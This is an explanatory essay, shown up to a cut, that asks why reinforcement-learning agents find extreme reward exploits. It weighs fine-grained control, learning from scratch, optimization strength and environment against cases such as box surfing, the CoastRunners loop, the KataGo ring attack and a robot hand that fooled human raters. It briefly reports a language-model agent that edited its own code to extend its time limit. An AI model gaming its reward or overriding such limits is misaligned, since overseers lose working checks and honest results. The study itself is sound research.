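# Fine-grained actions and learning from scratch as explanations of extreme exploits by AI agents

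## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A well-known weakness of this method is that agents often find ways to score well that their designers never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

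The oddest cases come from agents in physics simulators, many of them trained in the 2010s. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that surfed on boxes, agents that forced a ramp through a wall, and a humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet off the ground. Language-model agents, which act by writing text and sending requests to other software, tend to cheat in more familiar ways. One research agent in the same collection ran into a two-hour time limit and edited its own code to extend the limit.

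One explanation for the difference is that the older agents had very fine control over their simulated bodies and started from scratch, searching at random. A rival explanation is that their training optimized harder. It is easy to switch between these explanations without noticing, because "fine-grained", "random" and "optimized" each have several meanings.

### Two agents

In the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a standard test problem, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as it can without falling over. Every 0.015 seconds, the agent sets 17 joint torques (twisting forces), each to any value between −0.4 and 0.4. A full attempt lasts 1,000 of these steps, so the agent chooses 17,000 numbers in 15 seconds of simulated time. The neural network that chooses them usually starts with random weights, so the robot's first attempts are little more than twitching.

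*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model as an airline's booking agent. The model talks to a simulated customer and manages reservations through 13 software functions, six of which can change the airline's database. It acts by tool call, a structured request to run a named function, such as `book_reservation`, with stated arguments. The software checks some of these requests and returns an error if, for example, the payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules are not checked. The agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, and the software will accept a wrong number. A validated action is one that software checks for form or permission before carrying it out, so the booking agent's actions are validated only in part. The language model also starts with a good deal of knowledge, from its training on human text, about flights, customers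 and what booking agents normally do.

These two agents differ in how they act, where their training began, how heavily they were optimized, and what environment they act in. If one finds stranger exploits than the other, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible.

### Reward, proxy and exploit

OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens its online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. The humanoid's state is the position and velocity of every body part, and the booking agent's is the contents of the database and the conversation so far. The action space is the set of actions the agent can choose from at one step. A policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, and in current systems it is a neural network that assigns probabilities to actions.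 The reward is a number rating what has just happened, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

In one version of the search, the humanoid's network outputs an average torque for each joint, the program adds random noise, and the robot moves. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make those noisy choices more probable if the return was better than expected, or less probable if it was worse. The noise provides exploration, which means trying actions not yet known to be good. Exploration is needed because an algorithm of this kind can reinforce only what the agent has tried.

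Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want as a number, so they use a score that is easier to measure or optimize. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this score the proxy reward, and the score that measures what the designers wanted the true reward. The humanoid's proxy reward gives 5 points for every time step on which the torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, adds 1.25 times the forward speed, and subtracts small penalties for large torques and hard contacts, but it has no term that refers to the feet.

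An exploit is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Exploits are also possible in customer service. τ-bench scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking the agent's replies for the required information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore get full marks even if it breaks the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

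Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea precise. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected return of a policy π under each reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot in a house with three equally important rooms that is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. If it cleans just the attic, it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen instead, it scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

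Whether a proxy is hackable in this sense depends strongly on which policies are allowed. If the robot had no way to clean exactly the bedroom and the kitchen, no hackable pair would remain among its other options, and the same careless proxy would be harmless. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomized policy is allowed, a proxy is safe only if it ranks policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The options open to an agent can therefore determine whether an exploit exists, regardless of how the agent might find it.

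### Granularity and blank starts

Granularity is how finely an agent can act, and it covers three separate quantities.

Actions can be fine-grained in three ways. The first is how small the difference between two actions can be. Pan and colleagues vary this by rounding each action to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a larger ε means coarser control. The second is how often the agent acts. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) varies this by holding each action fixed for k steps. With k = 10, the humanoid would make 100 decisions in an attempt instead of 1,000. The third is how many controls the agent sets at once. The humanoid has 17, and the tasks in *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) have up to 38. Even with only three settings per joint, 17 joints allow about 129 million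 different actions at each step.

The three quantities can vary separately. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained the box-surfing agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Their controls were not continuous, because they chose forces from a fixed set of levels.

Refining an agent's controls adds to what it could do but can make any particular behaviour harder to find. Metelli and colleagues explain that a higher control frequency gives the agent a larger space of policies, but also shrinks the effect of each action until a learning algorithm can hardly tell a good one from a bad one, and so needs more experience. Seyde and colleagues likewise note that coarse actions often help exploration. The same trade-off appears in self-driving research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous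 Driving* (2025) contrasts broad decisions about behaviour with direct commands to the steering and accelerator, which offer more precise control but a larger space to search.

Learning from scratch, also called tabula rasa learning, is training that starts from random network weights, with no human examples. Papers use the term slightly differently. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) applies it to an agent whose visual network starts from random weights, while *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for learning without much prior knowledge of any kind, including stored data and the policies of earlier agents. By contrast, some agents start with a pretrained prior, meaning the tendencies a model learned from human data before any reward is applied. This prior is strong in language-model agents. According to *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided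 Exploration* (2026), their reinforcement learning begins from a policy already concentrated on likely outputs.

An agent can have fine-grained control without learning from scratch, and it can learn from scratch without fine-grained control. An engineer can train a robot on recordings of human movement and still let it control all 17 torques, or train a randomly initialized network to send booking requests, even if it learns slowly. Older simulated agents often had both properties and the typical language-model agent has neither, but only because people have built them that way.

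### Extreme states

Most exploits are not bizarre. The return without a confirmation is an exploit, but the agent and the database stay in ordinary states throughout. Goodhart's law helps explain what sets the surfing and sliding agents apart. It is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens, and the relevant one is extremal Goodhart. Let G(s) be how good a state s really is, and M(s) its score on the proxy. Selection keeps only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. While c is low, the remaining states are mostly ordinary, and M tracks G about as well as it did when the designers chose it. As c rises, the remaining states become unusual, and the relationship between M and G may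 not hold among them.

A proxy can fail at extreme values in two ways. The designers may have used a simplified model that was accurate only over the range they observed. Suppose that a robot's reward is its speed v, while the true value of moving at that speed is v − 0.01v³. At a speed of 1, the proxy is off by one per cent, which is too little to notice. At a speed of 10, the true value is zero, and beyond that it is negative, although the proxy keeps rising. Alternatively, the world or the instrument measuring it may behave differently past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so the relationship between measured wind and damage holds only up to that limit.

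*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than ordinary noise in a proxy because it involves a sharp change. With noise alone, where M is G plus random error, the top scorers will predictably be somewhat worse than they look.

An extreme state is one that is far outside what the designers pictured when they chose the proxy and in which the proxy and the true reward diverge. A robot lying in a strange heap and earning no proxy reward is not in an extreme state, because it meets only the first condition. That condition depends on the designers' expectations, not on the size of any force or speed, so a database could in principle be in an extreme state too.

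### Four explanations

An agent can learn to reach an extreme state only if the environment contains that state, the agent's controls can produce it, the agent encounters it in training, and training favours it over the alternatives. Four explanations of the gap between the older agents and language-model agents correspond to these four requirements. More than one could be true, but each leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false.

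One explanation is that fine-grained controls let agents reach extreme states that coarse controls rule out. The most direct test is to start from an exploit that an agent found with fine controls, coarsen the controls by rounding the actions or holding them for longer, and check whether any sequence of the remaining actions still leads to the same state. If usually none does, the explanation is supported. If agents with coarse controls still reach that state, it is wrong. Refining the controls and waiting for new exploits is a weaker test, because finer control also makes learning harder, and an agent may well miss an exploit that its controls now permit.

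The second explanation is learning from scratch. An agent that starts by acting at random visits states that a policy derived from human behaviour would not. To test this, an experiment should change only the starting weights and keep the simulator, the controls and the amount of training the same. If agents with random starting weights found extreme exploits and agents pretrained on human behaviour found few or none, that would strongly support the explanation. Finding the same exploits at a similar rate in the pretrained agents would refute it. If an exploit appears only late in training and takes a long, skilled sequence of actions, then early random actions did not find it, and learning from scratch matters less than it seems to.

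Another explanation is that stronger optimization perhaps finds extreme states whatever the actions. Krakovna and colleagues similarly write that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the effective search space of policies, as determined by model size, training steps, action space and observation space. That definition is reasonable for their purposes, but it counts finer control as stronger optimization, so no experiment could favour one explanation over the other. Separating them requires a narrower definition, in which optimization strength is how hard a search selects for a high score within a given set of options, measured for example by the number of candidates tried. If stronger optimization is the explanation, extreme exploits should become more common as the search intensifies,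 in agents with coarse controls as well as fine ones, while controls, starting weights and environment stay the same. This prediction fails if extra search leaves agents with coarse controls with the same mundane exploits as before, or if lightly trained agents with fine controls reach extreme states almost at once.

Finally, the environment may explain the extreme exploits, since only a physics simulator allows physical extremes. Dharna and colleagues observe that human players bring common sense to a game, whereas only the implemented rules constrain an agent. A simulator's rules about contact and friction leave gaps that a booking system cannot have, because it has no contact or friction. If the environment is the whole explanation, a language model controlling the humanoid's joints should produce physical exploits much like those of the older agents, and a blank-start agent connected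 to the booking service should produce none, however fine its actions. Systematic differences between agents in the same simulator would show that something else matters too. So would tool-using agents that drive ordinary software into states its designers expected as little as the designers of hide-and-seek expected box surfing. Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to take that possibility seriously. They treat a simulator bug as one case of a designer's false assumption, and they imagine a traffic-control agent that discovers security holes in the routing software. "Extreme" has to mean more than physically extreme here, because otherwise the environment explanation would be true by definition.

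## What classical agents found, sorted by how they acted

If agents reach extreme states because their controls are fine-grained, then agents with only a few buttons should have found mostly mundane exploits. The well-known cases from before language-model agents allow only a rough check, because nobody designed them as experiments on action spaces and they differ in many other ways. But one clear example is enough to show that an agent with coarse actions can reach an extreme state.

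### Forces, joints and circuits

The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues are probably the most famous case. Each agent was a sphere in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At every time step it chose from fixed levels of push along each of two horizontal axes and fixed levels of twist around the vertical axis. It could also grab the closest object or lock an object in place. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at each step when no seeker could see any of them, and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The reward had no term for boxes or ramps.

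The agents learned from scratch through self-play, playing against other agents that run the same network. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, or about 91 billion time steps, the seekers began to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

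Surfing works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to its own body even when it isn't touching the ground. Grabbing an object binds the agent to it, so a seeker that stands on a box and holds it can push itself along and take the box with it. A person standing on a real crate would have nothing to push against. Very fine gradations of force would probably add little to this exploit.

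The random actions of an untrained network don't explain surfing by themselves either, because surfing builds on skills with boxes and ramps that took the seekers a very long time to learn. Training with batches a quarter or an eighth of the usual size never reached the stage of locked ramps. When Baker and colleagues removed the arena's randomly placed walls, training produced between two and four of the six stages of strategy, so it did not reach surfing, which is the fifth.

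Precision seems to have mattered more for the ramp exploits. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders got rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, until the simulator's contact physics let it pass through the wall. Seekers, according to the technology news site Packt Hub, learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them upwards. Endless running needed hardly any precision. Before the arena had a boundary, some hiders picked up a box or a wall and kept running away with it, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers stopped this by adding walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square. All these agents had the same controls. With coarser controls, running and surfing would probably still work, but the ramp exploits might not.

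OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp an object. Here the reward came from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the method. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward that predicts these choices, according to the formula

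P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If R₁ is larger than R₂ by 1, for example, the network predicts that the person will choose clip 1 about 73 per cent of the time. Meanwhile the agent, which starts by acting at random, trains to maximize the predicted reward. For simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, which, like PPO, limits the size of each update.

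The people judging the hand saw it from a single camera angle. When the hand hovered between the camera and the object, it appeared to be holding the object, and the agent learned to put the hand there. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post doesn't give the amount of training for the hand, but a simulated robot learned to do backflips by the same method from about 900 comparisons and 70 hours of simulated experience.

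Although the agent had a hand to control, its exploit took less skill than the real task. Grasping an object requires coordinated fingers, whereas blocking a camera's view requires only moving the hand to the right place. Christiano and colleagues also found a related failure in agents that played Atari video games with only a joystick. In one test, a program that knew the game's true reward chose between clips in place of a person, but only at the start of training. On Pong, a simple tennis game, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

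Agents that act through continuous forces can also find exploits that have little to do with physics. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to apply PAIRED, a training method with three learners, to a simulated robot. Two learners took turns controlling the robot, and the third changed the resistance of its joints. The third was rewarded for the gap between the other two's scores, which the researchers hoped would lead it to create difficult but manageable conditions. Instead, it appeared to tell the two apart, and made the task easy for one and hard for the other. The researchers never fully established how it did so.

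The oldest case involves real hardware. In 2002 Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far, chose the settings of a board of programmable switches that connected transistors and other components. The researchers deliberately left out capacitors, the parts that normally set an oscillator's rhythm. As Dharna and colleagues recount, a circuit scored well for producing any signal, for matching a frequency of 25 kilohertz, and for holding that frequency steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was working as a radio receiver, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an antenna. It amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and the resulting signal happened to look stable over the 2-millisecond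 sampling period.

This exploit was physically extreme but did not use fine-grained control. The search selected an arrangement of switches for each candidate and did not steer anything from moment to moment. The fine detail was in the physical hardware, whose switches and copper tracks have electrical properties that a designer would not normally simulate.

### Buttons, orders and legal moves

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which the player steers with a few keys. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes training an agent on it with the game's own score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong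 way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The exploit came from an unlucky layout rather than a software fault. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. OpenAI suggested that learning from human demonstrations would also have prevented it, since the vast majority of people try to finish the race. This anticipates the argument that pretraining on human behaviour keeps agents away from strange exploits, but OpenAI reported no comparison to test it.

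Agents in StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, exploited the scoring in one case and the software around the game in another. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019, a separate agent commands each unit in a small battle with orders such as moving and attacking. To help the agents learn, the designers rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shields. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's alien races, grow back, so the agents learned to put off destroying Protoss units, let the shields recover, and damage them again.

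In other early experiments the agents received no such intermediate rewards. Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards kept rising and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the units were running out of the area the training software controlled. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them. The researchers later changed how the software handled the boundary.

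Leaving the battlefield takes only ordinary movement orders, but it led to a state the designers had not pictured. It also defeated the purpose of the exercise, because a program the researchers had not trained was earning the reward. The exploit relied on a handover between two pieces of software, which has no counterpart in contact physics or friction.

Atari games supply a similar case. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on it with an evolution strategy, an algorithm from the 1970s that works by mutation and selection. It starts from a network with random weights θ, here about 1.7 million of them. In each round it makes 798 copies, adds a different random vector σε to the weights of each, and lets every copy play one game. It then ranks the copies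 by score and moves the weights towards the best 50:

θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀),

where ε₁ belongs to the best copy and the w's are larger for better copies. The randomness is in the weights, not in the choice of buttons. Each copy always takes the action that its own network rates highest, so the search tries out whole ways of playing.

Each training run lasted 10 hours on 400 processors. In one run, the agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform in what looked like a random order. The platforms began to blink and the score shot up to nearly a million points, but the game did not move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The trick was also unreliable. In 30 test games that differed only in their first moments, the network scored low in 22.

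Another Q\*bert agent found a loop within the normal rules. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to gain an extra one, so the agent kept repeating the cycle.

These agents had very few actions to choose from, but they acted often. Each choice lasted four frames, so at the console's 60 frames a second they made 15 decisions a second. The Q\*bert agent's decision rate was much closer to the humanoid's 67 a second than to a booking agent's. A particular sequence of hops seems to have set off the bug, and no limit on the number of buttons would rule out that sequence.

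Go's rules are far stricter, since a player can only place a stone on a free point or pass, and the software refuses illegal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained agents to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each adversary began with random weights and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It chose moves by tree search, exploring possible continuations and using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. As it improved, it faced stronger versions of KataGo and then versions that searched more positions.

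The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers added a rule that restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

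They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary draws KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. It still loses to human amateurs because it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

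The weakness has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions of this kind, and the existing adversary almost stopped winning. After more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after further rounds of defence, a new version of the ring attack beat the May 2024 KataGo in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

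The researchers wanted the Go adversaries, unlike the other agents, to find a weakness, so winning this way did not exploit the adversaries' own reward. The proxy that failed was KataGo's estimate of its chances, which it had learned from games against itself, where such rings were presumably rare. The case still shows that checking each move does little to restrict where a sequence of moves can lead. The ring attack did not depend on fine control either, since one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked Go bot.

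Wang and colleagues give some support to the idea that learning from scratch matters. They write that starting from random weights makes an adversary more likely to look for weaknesses, whereas one that starts differently might just become a stronger Go player. However, they did not train an adversary on human games for comparison.

In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player sidesteps to dodge them. The networks predicted what would happen next, and the researchers used these predictions as a simulator to train a small controller with CMA-ES, a more elaborate evolution strategy. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out.

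In the real game, a player cannot extinguish fireballs by moving around. The controller could do so in the simulator because it had found states far from the training data, where the simulator's predictions were wrong. A policy that relies on such states fails in the real game, which makes this a clear case of extremal Goodhart. Sidestepping is about as coarse as control can be, but it was enough to exploit these errors.

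### The cases side by side

The table orders the cases roughly from continuous control to discrete moves. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Actions | World | Search | Training | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Continuous joint control | Simulated physics | Reinforcement learning from random behaviour, with a reward learned from people | – | Hovers in front of the object |
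| Hide-and-seek | Forces at fixed levels; grab; lock | Simulated physics | Self-play from scratch | 380 million games before surfing | Box surfing, endless running, ramps through walls |
| Evolved radio | Switch settings | Real hardware | Evolution | – | Amplifies signals from nearby computers |
| CoastRunners | A few keys | Video game | Reinforcement learning | – | Circles to hit the same targets |
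| StarCraft II, shields | Orders to units | Video game | Reinforcement learning | – | Lets enemy shields recover to damage them again |
| StarCraft II, boundary | Orders to units | Video game and training software | Reinforcement learning | – | Hands the battle to the built-in player |
| Q\*bert | Joystick | Video game | Evolution strategy from random weights | 10 hours on 400 processors | Sets off a bug worth nearly a million points |
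| Go, ring attack | Legal moves | Board game against a fixed program | Tree search and learning from random weights | 14% of KataGo's compute | Captures a ring that KataGo misjudges |
| Doom | Sidesteps | Learned simulator | Evolution strategy | – | Prevents or extinguishes fireballs |

Extreme exploits do not require fine-grained actions. Some button-and-move cases, such as circling for targets or farming shields, stay close to normal play, but the blinking Q\*bert platforms, the abandoned StarCraft battlefield and the vanishing fireballs are far from anything the designers pictured. The NetHack agent that hallucinated its way to its goal also used ordinary game commands. Checking actions did not prevent these results, because such a check only tests whether a single action is allowed and ignores where a long series of allowed actions leads. Fine control could still make these exploits more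 common or more extreme.

The exploits that look most extreme to a human viewer, with bodies and objects moving in impossible ways, came from physical environments. A Go program cannot push a ramp through a wall, however finely it acts. Engineers usually give continuous controls to agents that have something physical to move. The humanoid that slid on its hips and the agents that control plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, set continuous values in a physical world. Most game-playing agents have neither continuous controls nor realistic physics, so we cannot tell from comparing only these two groups whether the controls or the environment made the difference.

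Hide-and-seek and the evolved radio are more informative because they break the pattern. Both combined a physical world with discrete choices, and both produced physical extremes. This is weak evidence that the environment explains the extremes, since there are only two such cases and the hide-and-seek agents could still combine and time their pushes quite precisely. The table has no example of the opposite combination, continuous control without physics, such as an agent that sets prices to a fraction of a cent in a simulated market. If such agents regularly drove the market software into states its designers had never considered, and agents limited to whole dollars did not, fine control would look important even without a physical world.

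Collections of anecdotes also can't show how often exploits happen. Dharna and colleagues present 26 curated cases of agents doing something unintended, and Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 by April 2020, but neither collection counts the training runs in which nothing odd happened. OpenAI wrote of its hide-and-seek work that agents exploit their environments "quite often", which doesn't give a rate. If 1,000 runs with continuous control and 100,000 runs with buttons each produced ten strange exploits, a collector would list ten of each, although the rate was 100 times higher with continuous control. Collections could equally overstate the share of exploits that come from continuous control, since a robot sliding along on its hips makes a better video than a misjudged group of Go stones and is more likely to become famous.

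Chrabaszcz and colleagues report every final score, so their paper comes closest to giving a usable count. On Q\*bert, one of three runs with their evolution strategy reached the million-point bug. None of three runs with a rival evolution strategy did, despite having the same joystick and training time. Six runs are too few to establish a difference between the two methods, but they show that an agent can miss an exploit that another agent with identical controls finds.

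## What finer control puts within reach

The Q\*bert runs showed that what an agent can do with its controls is a separate question from what it learns to do in training. The first question is easier to reason about, because part of the answer follows from a short proof.

### The reachable set

Suppose that an agent starts in a state s₀, and that each action a turns the current state s into a new state f(s, a). Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, a survey of walking robots, describe robot simulators in this way. If A is the set of allowed actions, the reachable set R(A) contains every state that some sequence of those actions leads to. A state s belongs to R(A) if there are actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in A such that

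s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), …, and sₙ = s.

If the environment involves chance, a state counts as reachable when some sequence leads to it with a probability above zero.

Now let B be a larger action set that contains everything in A. Take any state in R(A). Some sequence of actions from A leads to it, and all of those actions are also in B, so an agent with B can follow the same sequence to the same state. Therefore

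if A ⊆ B, then R(A) ⊆ R(B).

An agent with B can follow every policy that uses only actions from A, so the best proxy score attainable with B is at least as high as the best attainable with A. Adding controls therefore cannot lower the maximum score or remove an exploit, as long as the environment and the reward stay the same.

Extra controls also cannot lower the best attainable true reward, and they may raise it, which sometimes makes an exploit less attractive. The best a robot hand with rigid fingers could do is hover in front of an object so that it appears to hold it. If its fingers could move, it might score just as well by actually grasping the object.

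A state can be in the reachable set without the agent ever visiting it. Suppose the humanoid has only three settings per joint, and a state requires one particular combination of settings at each of two successive steps. An agent choosing at random would need about 17 quadrillion attempts on average to reach that state.

The proof also requires the larger set to contain the smaller one, which finer control does not guarantee. An agent that can act at every step can imitate one that holds each action for ten steps. An agent with an extra joint can imitate one without it, provided that it can leave the joint alone. With rounding, containment depends on the step sizes. Every multiple of 0.2 is also a multiple of 0.1, but 0.3 is not a multiple of 0.2, so an agent that rounds to the nearest 0.2 cannot take every action available to one that rounds to the nearest 0.3, even though its control is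 finer. For the proof to apply, anyone who coarsens actions by rounding, as Pan and colleagues did in a traffic simulation, has to make each step size a multiple of the next finer one.

The proof also does not apply to the humanoid and the booking agent, because they act in different environments and neither action set contains the other.

### A push at 46 degrees

Suppose that an exploit works only if the agent pushes at a heading from 44 to 48 degrees, much as the hide-and-seek agents needed the right angle to force a ramp through a wall. Suppose also that the agent chooses among its available headings with equal probability.

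If the headings are 30 degrees apart, the agent has 12 of them. The nearest to those that work are 30 and 60 degrees, so it can't perform the exploit however long it trains. If they are 45 degrees apart, it has 8 headings, and the one at 45 degrees works, so each push has a 1 in 8 chance. If they are 1 degree apart, it has 360 headings, of which five work (44, 45, 46, 47 and 48), so the chance is 5 in 360, or 1 in 72.

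Going from 45-degree to 30-degree spacing makes the control finer but removes the exploit. This does not contradict the proof, because the 30-degree headings do not include 45 degrees. The 1-degree headings include all the others, so the exploit must be available with them, though it is nine times rarer than with 45-degree spacing. If the exploit needed three such pushes in a row, the chance would be 1 in 512 with 45-degree spacing and 1 in 373,248 with 1-degree spacing.

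The 45-degree agent is also lucky, because none of its eight headings would work if the exploit needed a push at 40 degrees, give or take 2. Only a spacing of 4 degrees or less guarantees a working heading wherever the 4-degree window falls.

Averaging over all possible positions of the window gives a less obvious result. With 45-degree spacing, the window contains a heading in 4 cases out of 45, and the agent then hits it 1 time in 8. The overall chance is

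4/45 × 1/8 = 4/360.

With 30-degree spacing the chance is 4/30 × 1/12, which is also 4/360, and any other even spacing gives the same answer. Finer control therefore leaves a random push just as likely to hit an exploit on average, but spreads that chance over more exploits. If 100 exploits of this kind were scattered at random around the circle, an agent with 45-degree spacing could find only about nine, but would find them quickly. An agent with 1-degree spacing could find all 100, given enough attempts. If fine control does lead to a greater variety of strange exploits, we should expect to see that variety mainly in agents that train for a long time.

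Real training builds on earlier attempts rather than making independent random guesses. If a push at 40 degrees scores slightly better than one at 30, a learning algorithm can work towards 46, and small steps help it do so. The calculation therefore applies best to exploits that give no reward until the agent gets them exactly right.

### Torques and target angles

Designers of walking robots have a real choice between more and less direct control. A torque policy sets each joint's torque itself. Ha and colleagues report that most learning systems for four-legged robots instead choose a target angle for each joint. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which is a fixed formula, then works out the torque:

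τ = k_p(q̄ − q) − k_d q̇.

Here τ is the torque, q̄ is the target angle, q is the current angle, and q̇ is how fast the joint is turning. The constant k_p sets how strongly the controller pulls the joint towards the target, like the stiffness of a spring, and k_d sets how strongly the controller resists movement, like a shock absorber.

*Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a PD controller with k_p = 20 and k_d = 0.5 to calculate the joint torques of a four-legged robot, so the neural network did not have to. If a joint is at rest 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) from its target, the torque is 20 × 0.5 = 10 newton-metres. If the joint is 0.1 radians away and turning towards the target at 4 radians per second, the pull towards the target and the resistance to the motion are both 2 newton-metres, so the torque is zero. If it gets any closer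 at that speed, the controller brakes it.

A PD controller also lets the network act less often. According to Ha and colleagues, the network typically sets 50 new targets a second, and the controller computes 1,000 torques a second. Without the controller, the network might have to produce all 1,000 torques itself.

Chen and colleagues point out that a PD controller smooths out jerky outputs from the network. The formula alone rules out very little, however. If the network acted as often as the controller and could choose any target, it could produce any torque τ by setting

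q̄ = q + (τ + k_d q̇)/k_p.

The filtering therefore comes from the slower rate and from limits on the targets. A network that sets 50 targets a second cannot reverse a joint's target more than 50 times a second. Between updates, the controller reduces the torque as the joint approaches the target. When k_p is low, the torque changes little as the joint moves, so this effect is weaker. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies with a low k_p behaved much like torque controllers.

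At least one well-known exploit probably depends on jerky torques that a PD controller would smooth out. According to Ha and colleagues, rewarding the standard MuJoCo humanoid for moving forward often produces a policy that shakes the joints back and forth at high frequency, so that the body glides along. A simulated motor delivers exactly the torques the policy commands, but a real motor cannot, so the trick would fail on a real robot. They compare the policy to bang-bang control, which drives a motor at full power in one direction or the other. This requires only two torque settings per joint, so rounding the torques would probably not prevent the exploit, but making the agent act less often might.

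### How the choice affects learning

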